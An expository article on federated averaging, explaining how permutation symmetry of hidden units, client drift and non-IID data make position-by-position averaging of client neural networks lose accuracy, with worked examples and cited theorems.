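# Permutation symmetry of hidden units and the averaging of client models in federated learning

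## Federated learning and the averaging of client models

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the trained copy to a central server, which combines the copies into one. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2017) introduced the name and the method that is still the usual baseline, which is to average each parameter across the copies. This method has a difficulty with neural networks because their hidden units can be in any order without changing what the network computes, a property called permutation symmetry. Two clients may therefore learn the same thing but store it in different units, so that averaging their models combines unrelated parts.

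### A small neural network

Take a network that sorts images of handwritten digits into ten classes. Its input is a list of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_D$, one for the brightness of each pixel; in MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images, $D$ is 784. Between input and output sits a layer of $L$ hidden units. Unit $l$ has one incoming weight $V_{dl}$ for each pixel and a constant $b_l$, the bias. It adds up the weighted inputs and passes the sum through an activation function $\sigma$:

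$$h_l = \sigma\Big(\sum_{d} x_d V_{dl} + b_l\Big)$$

A common choice for $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0, z)$, which outputs zero when the sum $z$ is negative and the sum itself otherwise. The network then multiplies $h_l$ by the outgoing weight $U_{lc}$ and adds the result to the score of each class $c$. Finally, the softmax function turns the ten scores into probabilities.

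*Bayesian Nonparametric Federated Learning of Neural Networks* (Yurochkin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) treats each hidden unit as a feature extractor. The unit's incoming weights determine which pattern it detects in the image, and its outgoing weights determine how much that pattern counts for or against each class. For example, a unit might respond to a vertical stroke and raise the scores of the digits 1 and 4. Larger networks stack several such layers. The smallest network McMahan and colleagues tested has two hidden layers of 200 units each and 199,210 weights in total, including biases.

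Training starts from random weights. The randomness is necessary: two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights would receive identical corrections forever and never come to do different jobs. It also means that the draw of the starting weights influences which unit ends up with the vertical stroke. A loss function then measures how wrong the predictions are, typically as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a small batch $b$ of examples, computes the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest, and moves all the weights $w$ a short way in the opposite direction:

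$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. One pass through the training data is an epoch.

### Why the data stay with the clients

Ordinary training needs all the examples in one place. McMahan and colleagues considered phones, whose useful data include every photo a user takes and everything typed on the keyboard, including passwords. These data are private and often large compared with the model. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) distinguishes this case, with up to millions of small clients, from one in which a few institutions, such as hospitals or banks, hold large datasets that they may not share.

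Federated learning guarantees that nobody has to collect the raw examples, but keeping them local does not by itself keep them secret. Bourgerie and colleagues explain that an attacker who sees a client's update can sometimes reconstruct the training images from it, pixel for pixel.

Communication is the other constraint. McMahan and colleagues assumed that clients upload at 1 MB/s or less and join only a few times a day, while computation on the device adds almost no burden. They therefore wanted each client to do a lot of computation between exchanges.

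### Federated averaging

Their algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg, repeats the following round:

1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends each of them the current weights $w_t$. Before the first round it draws these weights at random, once, for everybody.
2. Each chosen client $k$ starts from $w_t$ and runs SGD on its own $n_k$ examples for $E$ epochs. It arrives at weights $w_{t+1}^k$.
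3. The clients send these weights back.
4. The server takes the weighted mean, where $n$ is the number of examples that the participating clients hold together:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Suppose client A has 300 examples and client B has 100, and after local training three of A's weights are (0.8, −0.2, 1.0) and the corresponding weights in B are (−0.4, 0.6, 0.2). A counts for three quarters of the average and B for one quarter, so the first weight of the new model is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5. The second is 0 and the third is 0.8. Equal weighting would have given (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). *A Consistency Principle for Federated Learning* (Sun and Tao, 2026) explains that weighting each client k in proportion to its number of examples, $n_k$, gives every example the same influence, while uniform weighting gives every client the same influence.

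The server averages the weights position by position, so A's second weight is averaged only with B's second weight. In the example these two cancel to zero, so the combined model loses a connection that both clients used. The zero is a fair compromise between the clients' different values if the two weights belonged to units doing the same job, but an accident if the units did different jobs.

There is a case in which averaging is beyond reproach. Let every client take part and make exactly one gradient step on all its data. Write $F_k$ for the mean loss on client $k$'s data and $f$ for the mean loss on everybody's. Then

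$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\big(w_t - \eta \nabla F_k(w_t)\big) = w_t - \eta \nabla f(w_t)$$

and the average is precisely the model that one step of gradient descent on the combined data would have produced. After the first local step the equality breaks down, because each client computes its later gradients at weights of its own. FedAvg accepts this error in exchange for fewer rounds, and the exchange can be very good. McMahan and colleagues dealt the MNIST digits out at random to 100 clients, ten of which joined each round, and trained a small convolutional network to 99% accuracy. One step per round needed 626 rounds; five epochs in batches of ten needed 20.

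### Clients with different data

Assigning examples to clients at random makes the client datasets independent and identically distributed (IID), so each is a fair sample of the whole. Real client datasets are rarely IID. A hospital that specialises in one disease, for example, sees many cases of it. In the non-IID setting, $F_k$ may be a poor approximation of $f$, and the gain from local work shrinks. When McMahan and colleagues sorted MNIST by digit and gave most clients only two digits each, the same comparison gave 483 rounds against 229.

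Li, Diao and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos*, compared several kinds of difference between clients. Differences in the proportions of classes hurt FedAvg's accuracy most, especially when each client held a single class. Differences in the amount of data, or in how examples of the same class looked, had little effect. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, had earlier found that accuracy fell by up to about 55% with one class per client.

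Most simulations now draw the class shares from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of shares that add up to one. For each class, the experimenter draws a list with one share for each of the $J$ clients and divides the examples of that class accordingly. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how uneven the shares are. Each share has mean $1/J$ and variance $(J-1)/(J^2(J\alpha+1))$, which shrinks as $\alpha$ grows. The following figures are for ten clients.

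| $\alpha$ | Standard deviation of a client's share of a class (mean 10%) | Chance that a given client gets under 1% of a class | Chance that some client gets more than half of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21 points | 62% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 12 points | 23% | 15% |
| 10 | 3 points | practically none | practically none |

On a ten-class problem, a client at $\alpha = 0.1$ has almost no examples of about six classes and may have most of the examples of one or two others. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it lacks about two classes and has uneven amounts of the rest. At $\alpha = 10$ it has roughly 4% to 16% of every class, which is close to IID. The procedure also makes the datasets unequal in size, so the factor $n_k/n$ matters. Yurochkin and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.5$ in 2019, and the value has remained in use; *FedAgain* (2026), a study on identifying kidney stones, adopts it as an established convention.

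Results from different papers may not be comparable even when they use the same $\alpha$. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, draw a list of class shares for each client and divide $\alpha$ among the classes, so with ten classes, $\alpha = 1$ puts only 0.1 on each. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) also draws a list per client but puts the full $\alpha$ on every class. A value of 0.5 can therefore mean moderate skew in one experiment and close to one class per client in another.

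### Client drift

The usual explanation for the harm is client drift, a term that *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) made standard. During local training, each client's weights move toward the optimum for its own data. The server's average therefore moves toward the mean of these optima, which is generally not the optimum for all the data.

Averaging fully trained client models can miss the minimum of the mean loss, even when the model has a single weight $w$. Suppose two clients have equally many examples and the losses $F_1(w) = \tfrac12(w-1)^2$ and $F_2(w) = \tfrac92(w+1)^2$. Their own optima are 1 and −1, but the mean of the two losses is lowest at −0.8, because the second client's loss has nine times the curvature. If both clients train until they stop improving, the server averages 1 and −1 and gets 0. Another round gives 0 again, because each client returns to its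 own optimum from any starting point. Shorter local training brings the result closer to −0.8 but requires more rounds.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that client drift slows FedAvg even without noise, when every client takes part in every round and computes its gradients on all its data. Drift grows with the difference between the clients' datasets and with the number of local steps, as *Latent Information Sharing for Accelerating Federated Learning* (2026) also notes. But the distance between the clients is a poor measure of how much drift harms training. Sun and Tao give an example in which two clients have equally steep losses with optima at 1 and −1. Starting from 0, the clients move apart, but their average stays at 0, which minimizes their average loss.

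A model with one weight has no hidden units to reorder, so drift is a separate cause of bad averages, and a drop in accuracy on non-IID data does not by itself show that units have changed places. Hsu and colleagues tested FedAvg on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Accuracy fell to around 35% when clients came close to holding a single class each and only five of 100 joined each round, compared with 86% for training on the combined data. Adding momentum at the server, meaning a running sum of past updates, kept accuracy above 75%. Momentum does not reorder units, so most of that loss probably had little to do with their order.

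### Two points of comparison

The more demanding standard for judging a combined model is pooled training, which means training one network on all the clients' data in one place. Federated learning exists because this is ruled out in practice, but researchers can do it in a simulation, and they normally treat the result as an upper bound on what the combined model could attain.

The other standard of comparison is an ensemble, which keeps all the client models, runs each of them on the input and averages their predictions. The order of the hidden units does not affect an ensemble, because only the outputs are averaged and each output position stands for the same class in every model. If an ensemble does well and the averaged weights do badly, the clients had learned something that the weight averaging lost. The drawback of an ensemble is that it requires storage and computation for every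 client model. Yurochkin and colleagues use the ensemble as the upper reference point and the individual client models as the lower one when clients communicate only once. Over many rounds, FedAvg can outperform an ensemble. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with 16 clients by Wang, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Learning with Matched Averaging*, FedAvg reached 86.29% accuracy, while an ensemble sixteen times the size of one network reached 75.29%.

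### Three settings

How much the order of hidden units might matter depends on how far the client models have diverged from one another before the server averages them.

In standard FedAvg, all clients begin every round with the same weights. McMahan and colleagues adopted this shared initialization after they saw that averaging failed for two networks started from different random seeds. Hidden units can therefore become misaligned across clients only within a single round of local training, and the next broadcast removes any misalignment by giving every client the same weights again.

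In one-shot federated learning, clients train to completion and send their weights to the server once. The server can still give them a shared starting point, but their weights have much longer to move apart before averaging, and there is no later round to correct a poor average. McMahan and colleagues cite results showing that even for convex problems, which have no separate local minima, the averaged model is in the worst case no better than a single client's own, even when the data are IID.

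Merging models that already exist, which Yurochkin and colleagues call legacy models, is harder still. Their owners trained them separately, perhaps with different algorithms, and it is too late to start them from the same initial weights. The owners may also have lost the training data or had to delete it.

All of these settings use the same formula for the average, which matches position $i$ in one client with position $i$ in every other. This is safe at the input and output layers, where each position represents the same pixel or class in every client. In the hidden layers, nothing in the architecture ties a role to a position. Yurochkin and colleagues considered it unlikely that units with the same index correspond in separately trained networks, while clients with a shared start at least begin each round in agreement. The question is whether hidden unit $i$ has the same role in every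 client when the server takes its average.

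## Why hidden units can be reordered without changing what a network computes

In the digit classifier described above, hidden unit $l$ adds $U_{lc}h_l$ to the score of class $c$. Apart from a constant that belongs to no hidden unit, the score is therefore

$$y_c = \sum_{l=1}^{L} U_{lc}\,\sigma\Big(\sum_d x_d V_{dl} + b_l\Big)$$

Each term of the outer sum involves a single hidden unit, through its incoming weights, its bias and its outgoing weight to class $c$. The index $l$ only marks the unit's position in the list. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so swapping two units, along with all their weights and biases, leaves every score unchanged for every input.

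The same argument in matrix form carries over to larger networks. Let $W_1$ hold the incoming weights, with one column per hidden unit, and $W_2$ the outgoing weights, with one row per hidden unit. Multiplying $W_1$ on the right by an $L \times L$ permutation matrix $P$, which has a single 1 in each row and column, puts its columns in a new order. Multiplying $W_2$ on the left by the transpose $P^\top$ puts its rows in the same new order. Leaving out the biases, Wang and colleagues write the network as

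$$y = \sigma(xW_1P)\,P^{\top}W_2$$

and the result is the same for every choice of $P$. The proof uses two facts. Since $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately, it makes no difference whether one reorders before or after applying it: $\sigma(zP) = \sigma(z)P$. And $PP^\top$ is the identity matrix $I$, because $P^\top$ undoes the reordering. Hence

$$\sigma(xW_1P)\,P^{\top}W_2 = \sigma(xW_1)\,PP^{\top}W_2 = \sigma(xW_1)\,W_2$$

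If the layer has biases, the vector $b$ becomes $bP$ and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The proof makes no assumption about the data or the training, so it holds for random weights as well as trained ones. It does assume that all units in the layer use the same activation function. If unit 7 used a different activation function from unit 8, the two could not simply be swapped. In *Federated Learning with Position-Aware Neurons*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) say that ordinary units have nothing to do with their positions.

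There are $L$ choices for the first position, $L-1$ for the second and so on, which gives $L!$ orders. If no two units have identical weights, these orders give $L!$ different weight settings that all compute the same function. For $L = 100$, $L!$ is about $9.3 \times 10^{157}$.

### An example with two hidden units

Take a network with one input, two ReLU hidden units, one output and no biases. Its hidden weights are (1, −1) and its output weights are (1, −1), so it computes

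$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x$$

For positive $x$ only the first unit is active, and for negative $x$ only the second unit is. Swapping the units gives hidden weights (−1, 1) and output weights (−1, 1).

| Input | Hidden units, original network | Output | Hidden units, swapped network | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (3, 0) | 3 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 3 | (0, 3) | 0 × (−1) + 3 × 1 = 3 |
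| −3 | (0, 3) | 0 × 1 + 3 × (−1) = −3 | (3, 0) | 3 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −3 |

The two networks compute the same function even though they differ in the sign of every weight. But each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights have to move together. A network with the swapped hidden weights (−1, 1) and the original output weights (1, −1) computes $-x$ instead of $x$.

### Deep networks

In a deep network, layer $n$ computes $x_n = \sigma(x_{n-1}W_n + b_n)$ from the outputs of the layer before it. Each hidden layer can have an order of its own, given by a permutation matrix $P_n$, provided that the weights change as follows:

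$$W_n' = P_{n-1}^{\top}\, W_n\, P_n, \qquad b_n' = b_n P_n, \qquad P_0 = P_N = I$$

Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, give the same rule for column vectors. An inner weight matrix changes on both sides. Its columns follow the new order of its own layer's units, while its rows follow the order in which the previous layer delivers its outputs. Suppose that the previous layer delivers $x_{n-1}P_{n-1}$, the right numbers in a new order. Then layer $n$ computes

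$$\sigma(x_{n-1}P_{n-1}P_{n-1}^{\top}W_nP_n + b_nP_n) = \sigma(x_{n-1}W_n + b_n)\,P_n = x_nP_n$$

which is again the right numbers in a new order. The last layer has $P_N = I$, so the outputs come out in their original order. Inputs and outputs keep their order because their positions stand for particular pixels and classes.

Each hidden layer can be reordered independently, so the total number of orderings is the product of the number for each layer. The smallest network that McMahan and colleagues tested has two hidden layers of 200 units each, which gives $(200!)^2$, or about $6 \times 10^{749}$, equivalent orderings.

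### Convolutional, residual and recurrent networks

A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces a channel, which is a map of how strongly the filter responds at each place. Wang and colleagues show that channels can be reordered like hidden units, provided the input channels of the next layer are reordered in the same way. Pooling, which shrinks each map by summarising neighbouring places, works within a channel and so does not affect this. The places within a map cannot be reordered independently, because the same filter applies to all of them. A layer with 32 channels on a grid of 28 by 28 places computes 25,088 numbers, but only its channels can be reordered independently, which gives $32!$ orders, about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$. If a fully connected layer follows, each channel supplies it with 784 inputs, which have to move together.

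Residual networks restrict this freedom. They are made of blocks, and a connection called a shortcut adds each block's input to the block's result. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, work through a block with two convolutions, where $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the filters and $*$ stands for convolution:

$$h' = h + \sigma\big(K_2 * \sigma(K_1 * h + b_1) + b_2\big)$$

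The channels between the two convolutions of a residual block can take any order, but the block's output channels must follow the order of its input $h$, because the shortcut adds channel $i$ of $h$ to channel $i$ of the processed signal. If the orders differed, the shortcut might add a map of vertical edges to a map of red patches. All the blocks in a stack must therefore share one order for their inputs and outputs. For example, a convolutional layer with 64 channels, followed by five blocks with 64 channels inside and out, has eleven convolutions. Their channels could be ordered in $(64!)^{11}$ ways without shortcuts, but shortcuts reduce this to $(64!)^6$, with one factor for the shared order and one for the inside of each block. Some shortcuts have their own weight matrix, typically where the number of channels changes. Such a matrix can convert one order to another, so the blocks before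 and after it can use different orders.

A recurrent network reads a sequence, such as a text, one element at a time, and feeds the outputs of its hidden units back to them at the next step:

$$h_t = \sigma(h_{t-1}H + x_tW)$$

The hidden-to-hidden matrix $H$ connects the layer to itself. Its rows and columns refer to the same units, so a single permutation has to act on both: $H$ becomes $P^\top HP$ and $W$ becomes $WP$. With two units, swapping them has this effect:

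$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} d & c \\ b & a \end{pmatrix}$$

The weights $a$ and $d$, which connect each unit to itself, stay on the diagonal. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common recurrent design, has several matrices in place of $H$ and several in place of $W$, and the same permutation must apply to all of them.

### Attention heads

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain ordinary fully connected layers, to which the rule for deep networks applies, and attention layers. An attention layer passes information between the tokens of a text, which are words or parts of words. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. In head $i$, the query and key matrices $W^Q_i$ and $W^K_i$ determine how much each token draws on each other token, and the value and output matrices $W^V_i$ and $W^O_i$ determine what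 it receives. With one row of $X$ per token, and leaving out a constant scaling factor, the layer computes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{h} \mathrm{softmax}\big((XW^Q_i)(XW^K_i)^{\top}\big)\,XW^V_iW^O_i$$

The output of multi-head attention is a sum over heads, so reordering the heads only reorders the terms, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) points out. Each head's query, key, value and output matrices must be reordered together.

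The coordinates inside a head can also change places, but they cannot move to another head. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) finds that for two heads with four coordinates each, 1,152 of the 40,320 possible orders keep each head's coordinates together and preserve the function. The rest mix the heads and in general change it. A method that treated all eight coordinates as interchangeable hidden units would therefore mostly consider reorderings that generally change what the network computes.

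### Why separate training runs arrive at different orders

The loss depends on the weights only through the function the network computes, so reordering the hidden units of a good solution, along with their weights, leaves the loss equally low. The random starting weights, rather than the training objective, therefore determine which order training produces.

The two-unit network shows how. Suppose that gradient descent trains it, in small steps, to reproduce $f(x) = x$ for positive and negative inputs:

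- If the hidden and the output weights both start at (0.5, −0.5), the first unit is active for positive inputs and the second for negative ones. Training strengthens both until the weights reach (1, −1) and (1, −1).
- If both pairs start at (−0.5, 0.5), the roles are reversed and training ends at the swapped network.
- If both pairs start at (0.5, 0.5), the units stay identical. Neither is ever active for a negative input, so the network never learns to reproduce one.

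In a layer of any size, initialization normally draws the weights of all units independently from the same distribution, so a set of starting weights and its reordered version are equally likely. Each gradient step treats the units alike, so training from the reordered weights on the same batches of data ends at the reordered version of the same solution. Training is therefore equally likely to reach a given solution with its hidden units in any order.

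Suppose two runs with separately drawn starting weights find the same solution up to the order of its $L$ units. The chance that the orders agree completely is $1/L!$. Each unit has a $1/L$ chance of being in the same position in both networks, so on average one unit does, regardless of $L$. Real runs may also learn units that have no counterpart in the other network, and then no reordering makes the weights equal. In FedAvg, by contrast, all clients start from the same randomly drawn weights.

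### When the function determines the weights up to order

Two networks could compute the same function and still have different weights after their hidden units were put in the same order, if many other changes to the weights also preserved the function. Hecht-Nielsen began the search for such changes in 1990, and which ones exist turned out to depend on the activation function. The theorems that followed are about networks that agree exactly on every input. Client models trained on different data do not agree that closely, so the theorems identify which differences in the weights do not affect the function, but not how similar the clients are.

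The early results concern the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped activation function with $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$. Reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights and bias reverses the sign of its output, and reversing the signs of its outgoing weights as well cancels the effect. Each of the $H$ hidden units can be flipped independently, which raises the number of equivalent settings from $H!$ to $2^H H!$. In *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) count 3.7 billion equivalent settings for ten hidden units.

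Sussmann proved in 1992 that for one hidden layer of tanh units there is nothing else, provided that the network has no redundant units. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, lists the four ways in which a unit can be redundant:

- Its outgoing weights are zero.
- Its incoming weights are zero, so that its output is constant.
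- Another unit has the same incoming weights and bias.
- Another unit has the same incoming weights and bias with all signs reversed.

In each case a smaller network could compute the same function, and the spare unit allows some weights to vary without changing that function. For example, if two units have the same incoming weights and bias, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so outgoing weights of 3 and 1 give the same result as 2 and 2. Weights drawn at random practically never meet these conditions exactly, but Farrugia-Roberts warns that training does not select weights at random and may favour such simple solutions.

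A spare unit also allows hidden units to be reordered gradually without changing the network's function along the way. If unit C has outgoing weights of zero, its incoming weights have no effect, so they can change gradually until they equal those of unit A. A's outgoing weights can then pass gradually to C, because the two units now produce the same output and only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. This leaves A spare, so the same steps can move B into A's place, and then A's former weights from C into B's place. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) considers networks of the smallest width that can solve a task perfectly. Their equivalent solutions are isolated points in the space of weights, and one extra unit in each layer is enough to join all of these points into a single connected set.

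Fefferman and Markel proved in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* (1993) that two deep tanh networks with the same output differ at most by reorderings and sign flips. Their proof assumes, among other things, that no bias is zero and no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value. *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019) notes that these assumptions exclude only a set of measure zero, so weights drawn at random satisfy them with probability one.

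ReLU networks are less orderly. In general they do not allow the sign flip, but one can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved for one hidden layer that reordering and this rescaling are the only symmetries on a dense set of weight settings, so that an arbitrarily small change to any network's weights can lead to one without further symmetries. Apart from plainly redundant units, all the exceptions come from one identity:

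$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$$

This is the identity behind the two-unit example, which is itself an exception. Give its hidden units biases of 5 and −5 and its output a bias of −5, and it computes $(x + 5) - 5 = x$ as before, although neither reordering nor rescaling leads from one set of weights to the other. Any other number would do in place of 5. Ramakrishnan also gives a less obvious case with two inputs and three hidden units:

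$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2-1) - 6$$

$$= \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2+2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2+1) - 10$$

Here the incoming weights and biases of all three units have changed sign, while their outgoing weights have stayed the same. By the identity, each unit's sign change alters the output by a linear function of the inputs. The three alterations add up to a constant, which a change in the output bias cancels.

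This example contradicts a lemma in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023), which used the lemma to prove that deep networks without additional symmetries exist whenever no layer is narrower than the input. Within weeks of the example, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved a broader theorem in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, showing that every fully connected ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a region of weight settings where the function determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling. They also constructed regions where this fails even though no unit is superfluous. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes networks that have additional symmetries even though every pair of consecutive layers has only the standard ones.

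Some weights and biases can change slightly without changing what the network computes. For example, a unit beyond the first hidden layer receives only non-negative inputs from the ReLU units before it, so if its incoming weights and bias are all negative, it never becomes active, and small changes to them have no effect. Similarly, if two units in neighbouring layers are never active for the same input, the weight between them does not affect the output.

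Grigsby and colleagues estimated how often ReLU networks have symmetries beyond permutation and rescaling at initialization. For 5,000 random weight settings per architecture, they counted the independent ways in which small weight changes alter the function, and checked whether the count reached the maximum that rescaling permits. A lower count indicates additional symmetries. With four layers of weights, the count reached the maximum in 25% of networks of width 5, 48% at width 10 and 66% at width 15. With six layers, it did so in only 1%, 3% and 5%. The input dimension grew with the width; when it was fixed at 5, wider networks reached the maximum slightly less often. The networks were tiny and untrained, so these percentages provide little evidence about trained image classifiers, but they show that additional symmetries are not rare in deep ReLU networks.

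Most of this additional freedom exists only for particular weights. Some rules for changing the weights, however, preserve the function of every network of a given architecture. Deng and colleagues proved that, for fully connected, convolutional and residual ReLU networks, every sufficiently smooth rule of this kind combines a fixed reordering of the channels with a positive rescaling. A general method for undoing symmetries in these networks therefore has to handle only reordering and rescaling, and handling any other symmetry requires inspecting the individual network.

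*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proved a converse theorem for attention too. For almost all weights, two attention layers compute the same function only if they differ by the order of their heads and by invertible changes of coordinates within each head. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to rotary positional encodings, which many current language models use to track word order. These encodings rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by angles that depend on the token's position, and each pair rotates at its own speed. The heads can still be reordered without changing the function, and so can the value coordinates within a head. The query and key coordinates cannot, because a change of coordinates must now preserve the pairs and their direction of rotation, which no reordering does.

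## What happens when differently ordered networks are averaged

The two-unit network that computes $f(x) = x$ has hidden weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1) in one order, and (−1, 1) for both in the other. If two clients each learn a different version, averaging their weights position by position makes every weight 0, so the combined network outputs 0 for every input. Averaging the clients' outputs instead would still give $x$.

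Further training does not repair this network. The gradient for an output weight is proportional to the hidden unit's output, and the gradient for a hidden weight is proportional to the output weight. Both gradients are zero, so clients that start the next round from these weights do not change them.

Exact cancellation is rare in larger networks, but a similar problem occurs whenever two clients have the same pair of units in opposite orders. Averaging then gives both positions the same incoming and outgoing weights. The combined network has two identical units where each client had two different ones, and later training cannot make them differ.

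### The general case

Wang and colleagues consider two clients with similar data that arrive at the same optimal weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, except for the order of the hidden units. One client has $W_1P$ and $P^\top W_2$, the other $W_1P'$ and $P'^\top W_2$. With $L$ hidden units in random order, $P$ and $P'$ almost certainly differ. As Wang and colleagues point out, the average

$$\tfrac12\,(W_1P + W_1P')$$

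is then not a reordering of $W_1$ at all. One way to prove this is to compare the sizes of the weights. Let $a$ and $b$ be the incoming weight vectors of the two clients at some position. Then

$$\Big\|\frac{a+b}{2}\Big\|^2 = \frac{\|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2}{2} - \frac{\|a-b\|^2}{4}$$

Summed over all positions, the first term on the right is the sum of the squared weights in $W_1$, since both clients have the same columns. The second term is positive wherever $a$ and $b$ differ. The average therefore has a smaller sum of squares than $W_1$, whereas reordering the columns of $W_1$ would leave the sum unchanged. The proof assumes that no two hidden units have the same incoming weights.

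Undoing the permutations before averaging solves the problem:

$$\tfrac12\,(W_1PP^\top + W_1P'P'^\top) = W_1, \qquad \tfrac12\,(PP^\top W_2 + P'P'^\top W_2) = W_2$$

The server, however, receives only the products $W_1P$ and $W_1P'$, and has to work out from them which units correspond.

Misalignment can also be partial. If only two of 200 units are in a different order in the two clients' networks, averaging keeps the other 198 intact.

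### Shrinking weights

Averaging unrelated weight vectors makes them shorter. Suppose that $K$ clients have incoming weight vectors $v_1, \dots, v_K$ at the same position, each of length 1 and orthogonal to the others, so that $v_j \cdot v_k = 0$ whenever $j \neq k$. The squared length of their mean is

$$\Big\|\frac1K\sum_k v_k\Big\|^2 = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_j\sum_k v_j\cdot v_k = \frac{K}{K^2} = \frac1K$$

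because only the $K$ products of a vector with itself differ from zero. The mean therefore has length $1/\sqrt K$, which is 0.71 for two clients, 0.25 for 16 and 0.1 for 100.

Weight vectors drawn independently are nearly orthogonal. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.04. Training may make the clients' vectors more similar. If every pair of $K$ unit vectors has cosine $c$, their mean has squared length $(1 + (K-1)c)/K$, so with 16 clients and $c = 0.1$ the mean has length 0.40.

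Averaging weakens each client's pattern more than it shortens the weight vector. In the orthogonal case, the component of the mean along any one client's vector is $1/K$, or one sixteenth for 16 clients. Multiplying the averaged weights by four would restore their length to 1, but the component along each client's vector would be only a quarter. The rest of the vector would come from the other fifteen clients.

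Averaging can shrink weights enough to delay learning at the start of training. In *Initialisation and Network Effects in Decentralised Federated Learning* (Badie-Modiri, Boldrini and colleagues, 2024), $n$ devices drew their own starting weights and averaged with their neighbours in a communication network, without a central server. In the early rounds, averaging changed the weights by several orders of magnitude more than training did. Where all devices are equally central in the network, the spread of each device's weights falls towards $1/\sqrt n$ of its initial value. The usual starting weights are scaled to keep signals from growing or fading as they pass through the layers, and averaging makes them too small to do this. The test loss stayed on a plateau, which lasted longer when more devices took part. Multiplying the starting weights by $\sqrt n$ removed the plateau without any reordering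 of hidden units. This remedy suits the start of training, when the weights are random and there are no learned patterns to recover.

In trained networks, the shrinking shows up in the activations. A first-layer unit in the average of two networks receives, before the activation function, the mean of the values $X_1$ and $X_2$ that the units at its position receive in the original networks. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ vary equally strongly from input to input and have correlation $\rho$, then

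$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{X_1+X_2}{2}\Big) = \frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(X_1)$$

so averaging two uncorrelated units halves the variance. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, named this effect variance collapse and found that it gets worse from layer to layer. In the average of two 35-layer networks trained on MNIST, the variance had fallen to nearly zero by the last layer, even though they had matched the units first. Without matching, the collapse was more severe. A network whose last hidden layer gives nearly the same output for every image can no longer tell the images apart.

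### Layers from different clients

More damage arises where two averaged layers meet. Leave out the activation function and the biases for the moment, so that client $k$ computes $xW_1^{(k)}W_2^{(k)}$. The average of $K$ such networks computes

$$x\Big(\frac1K\sum_j W_1^{(j)}\Big)\Big(\frac1K\sum_k W_2^{(k)}\Big) = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_j\sum_k xW_1^{(j)}W_2^{(k)}$$

The right-hand side has $K^2$ terms, and only the $K$ terms with $j = k$ are functions that some client learned. With 16 clients, 240 of the 256 terms apply one client's outgoing weights to another client's hidden units.

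These cross terms are harmless if all clients store the same solution in the same order, since every term is then the same function. If the orders differ, a cross term is $xW_1P_jP_k^\top W_2$, which gives units the outgoing weights of other units. A vertical stroke might then count as evidence for an 8 because the other client has a loop detector at that position. In the two-unit example without ReLU, each ordering computes $2x$, because 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2. Each of the two cross terms computes $-2x$, because 1 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 = −2, so the mean of the four terms is zero.

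The proportion of terms that come from a single client shrinks with depth. For $K$ clients and a linear network with $N$ layers of weights, the product of the averaged weights has $K^N$ terms, of which $K$ take every layer's weights from the same client. With 16 clients and three layers, that is 16 of 4,096 terms.

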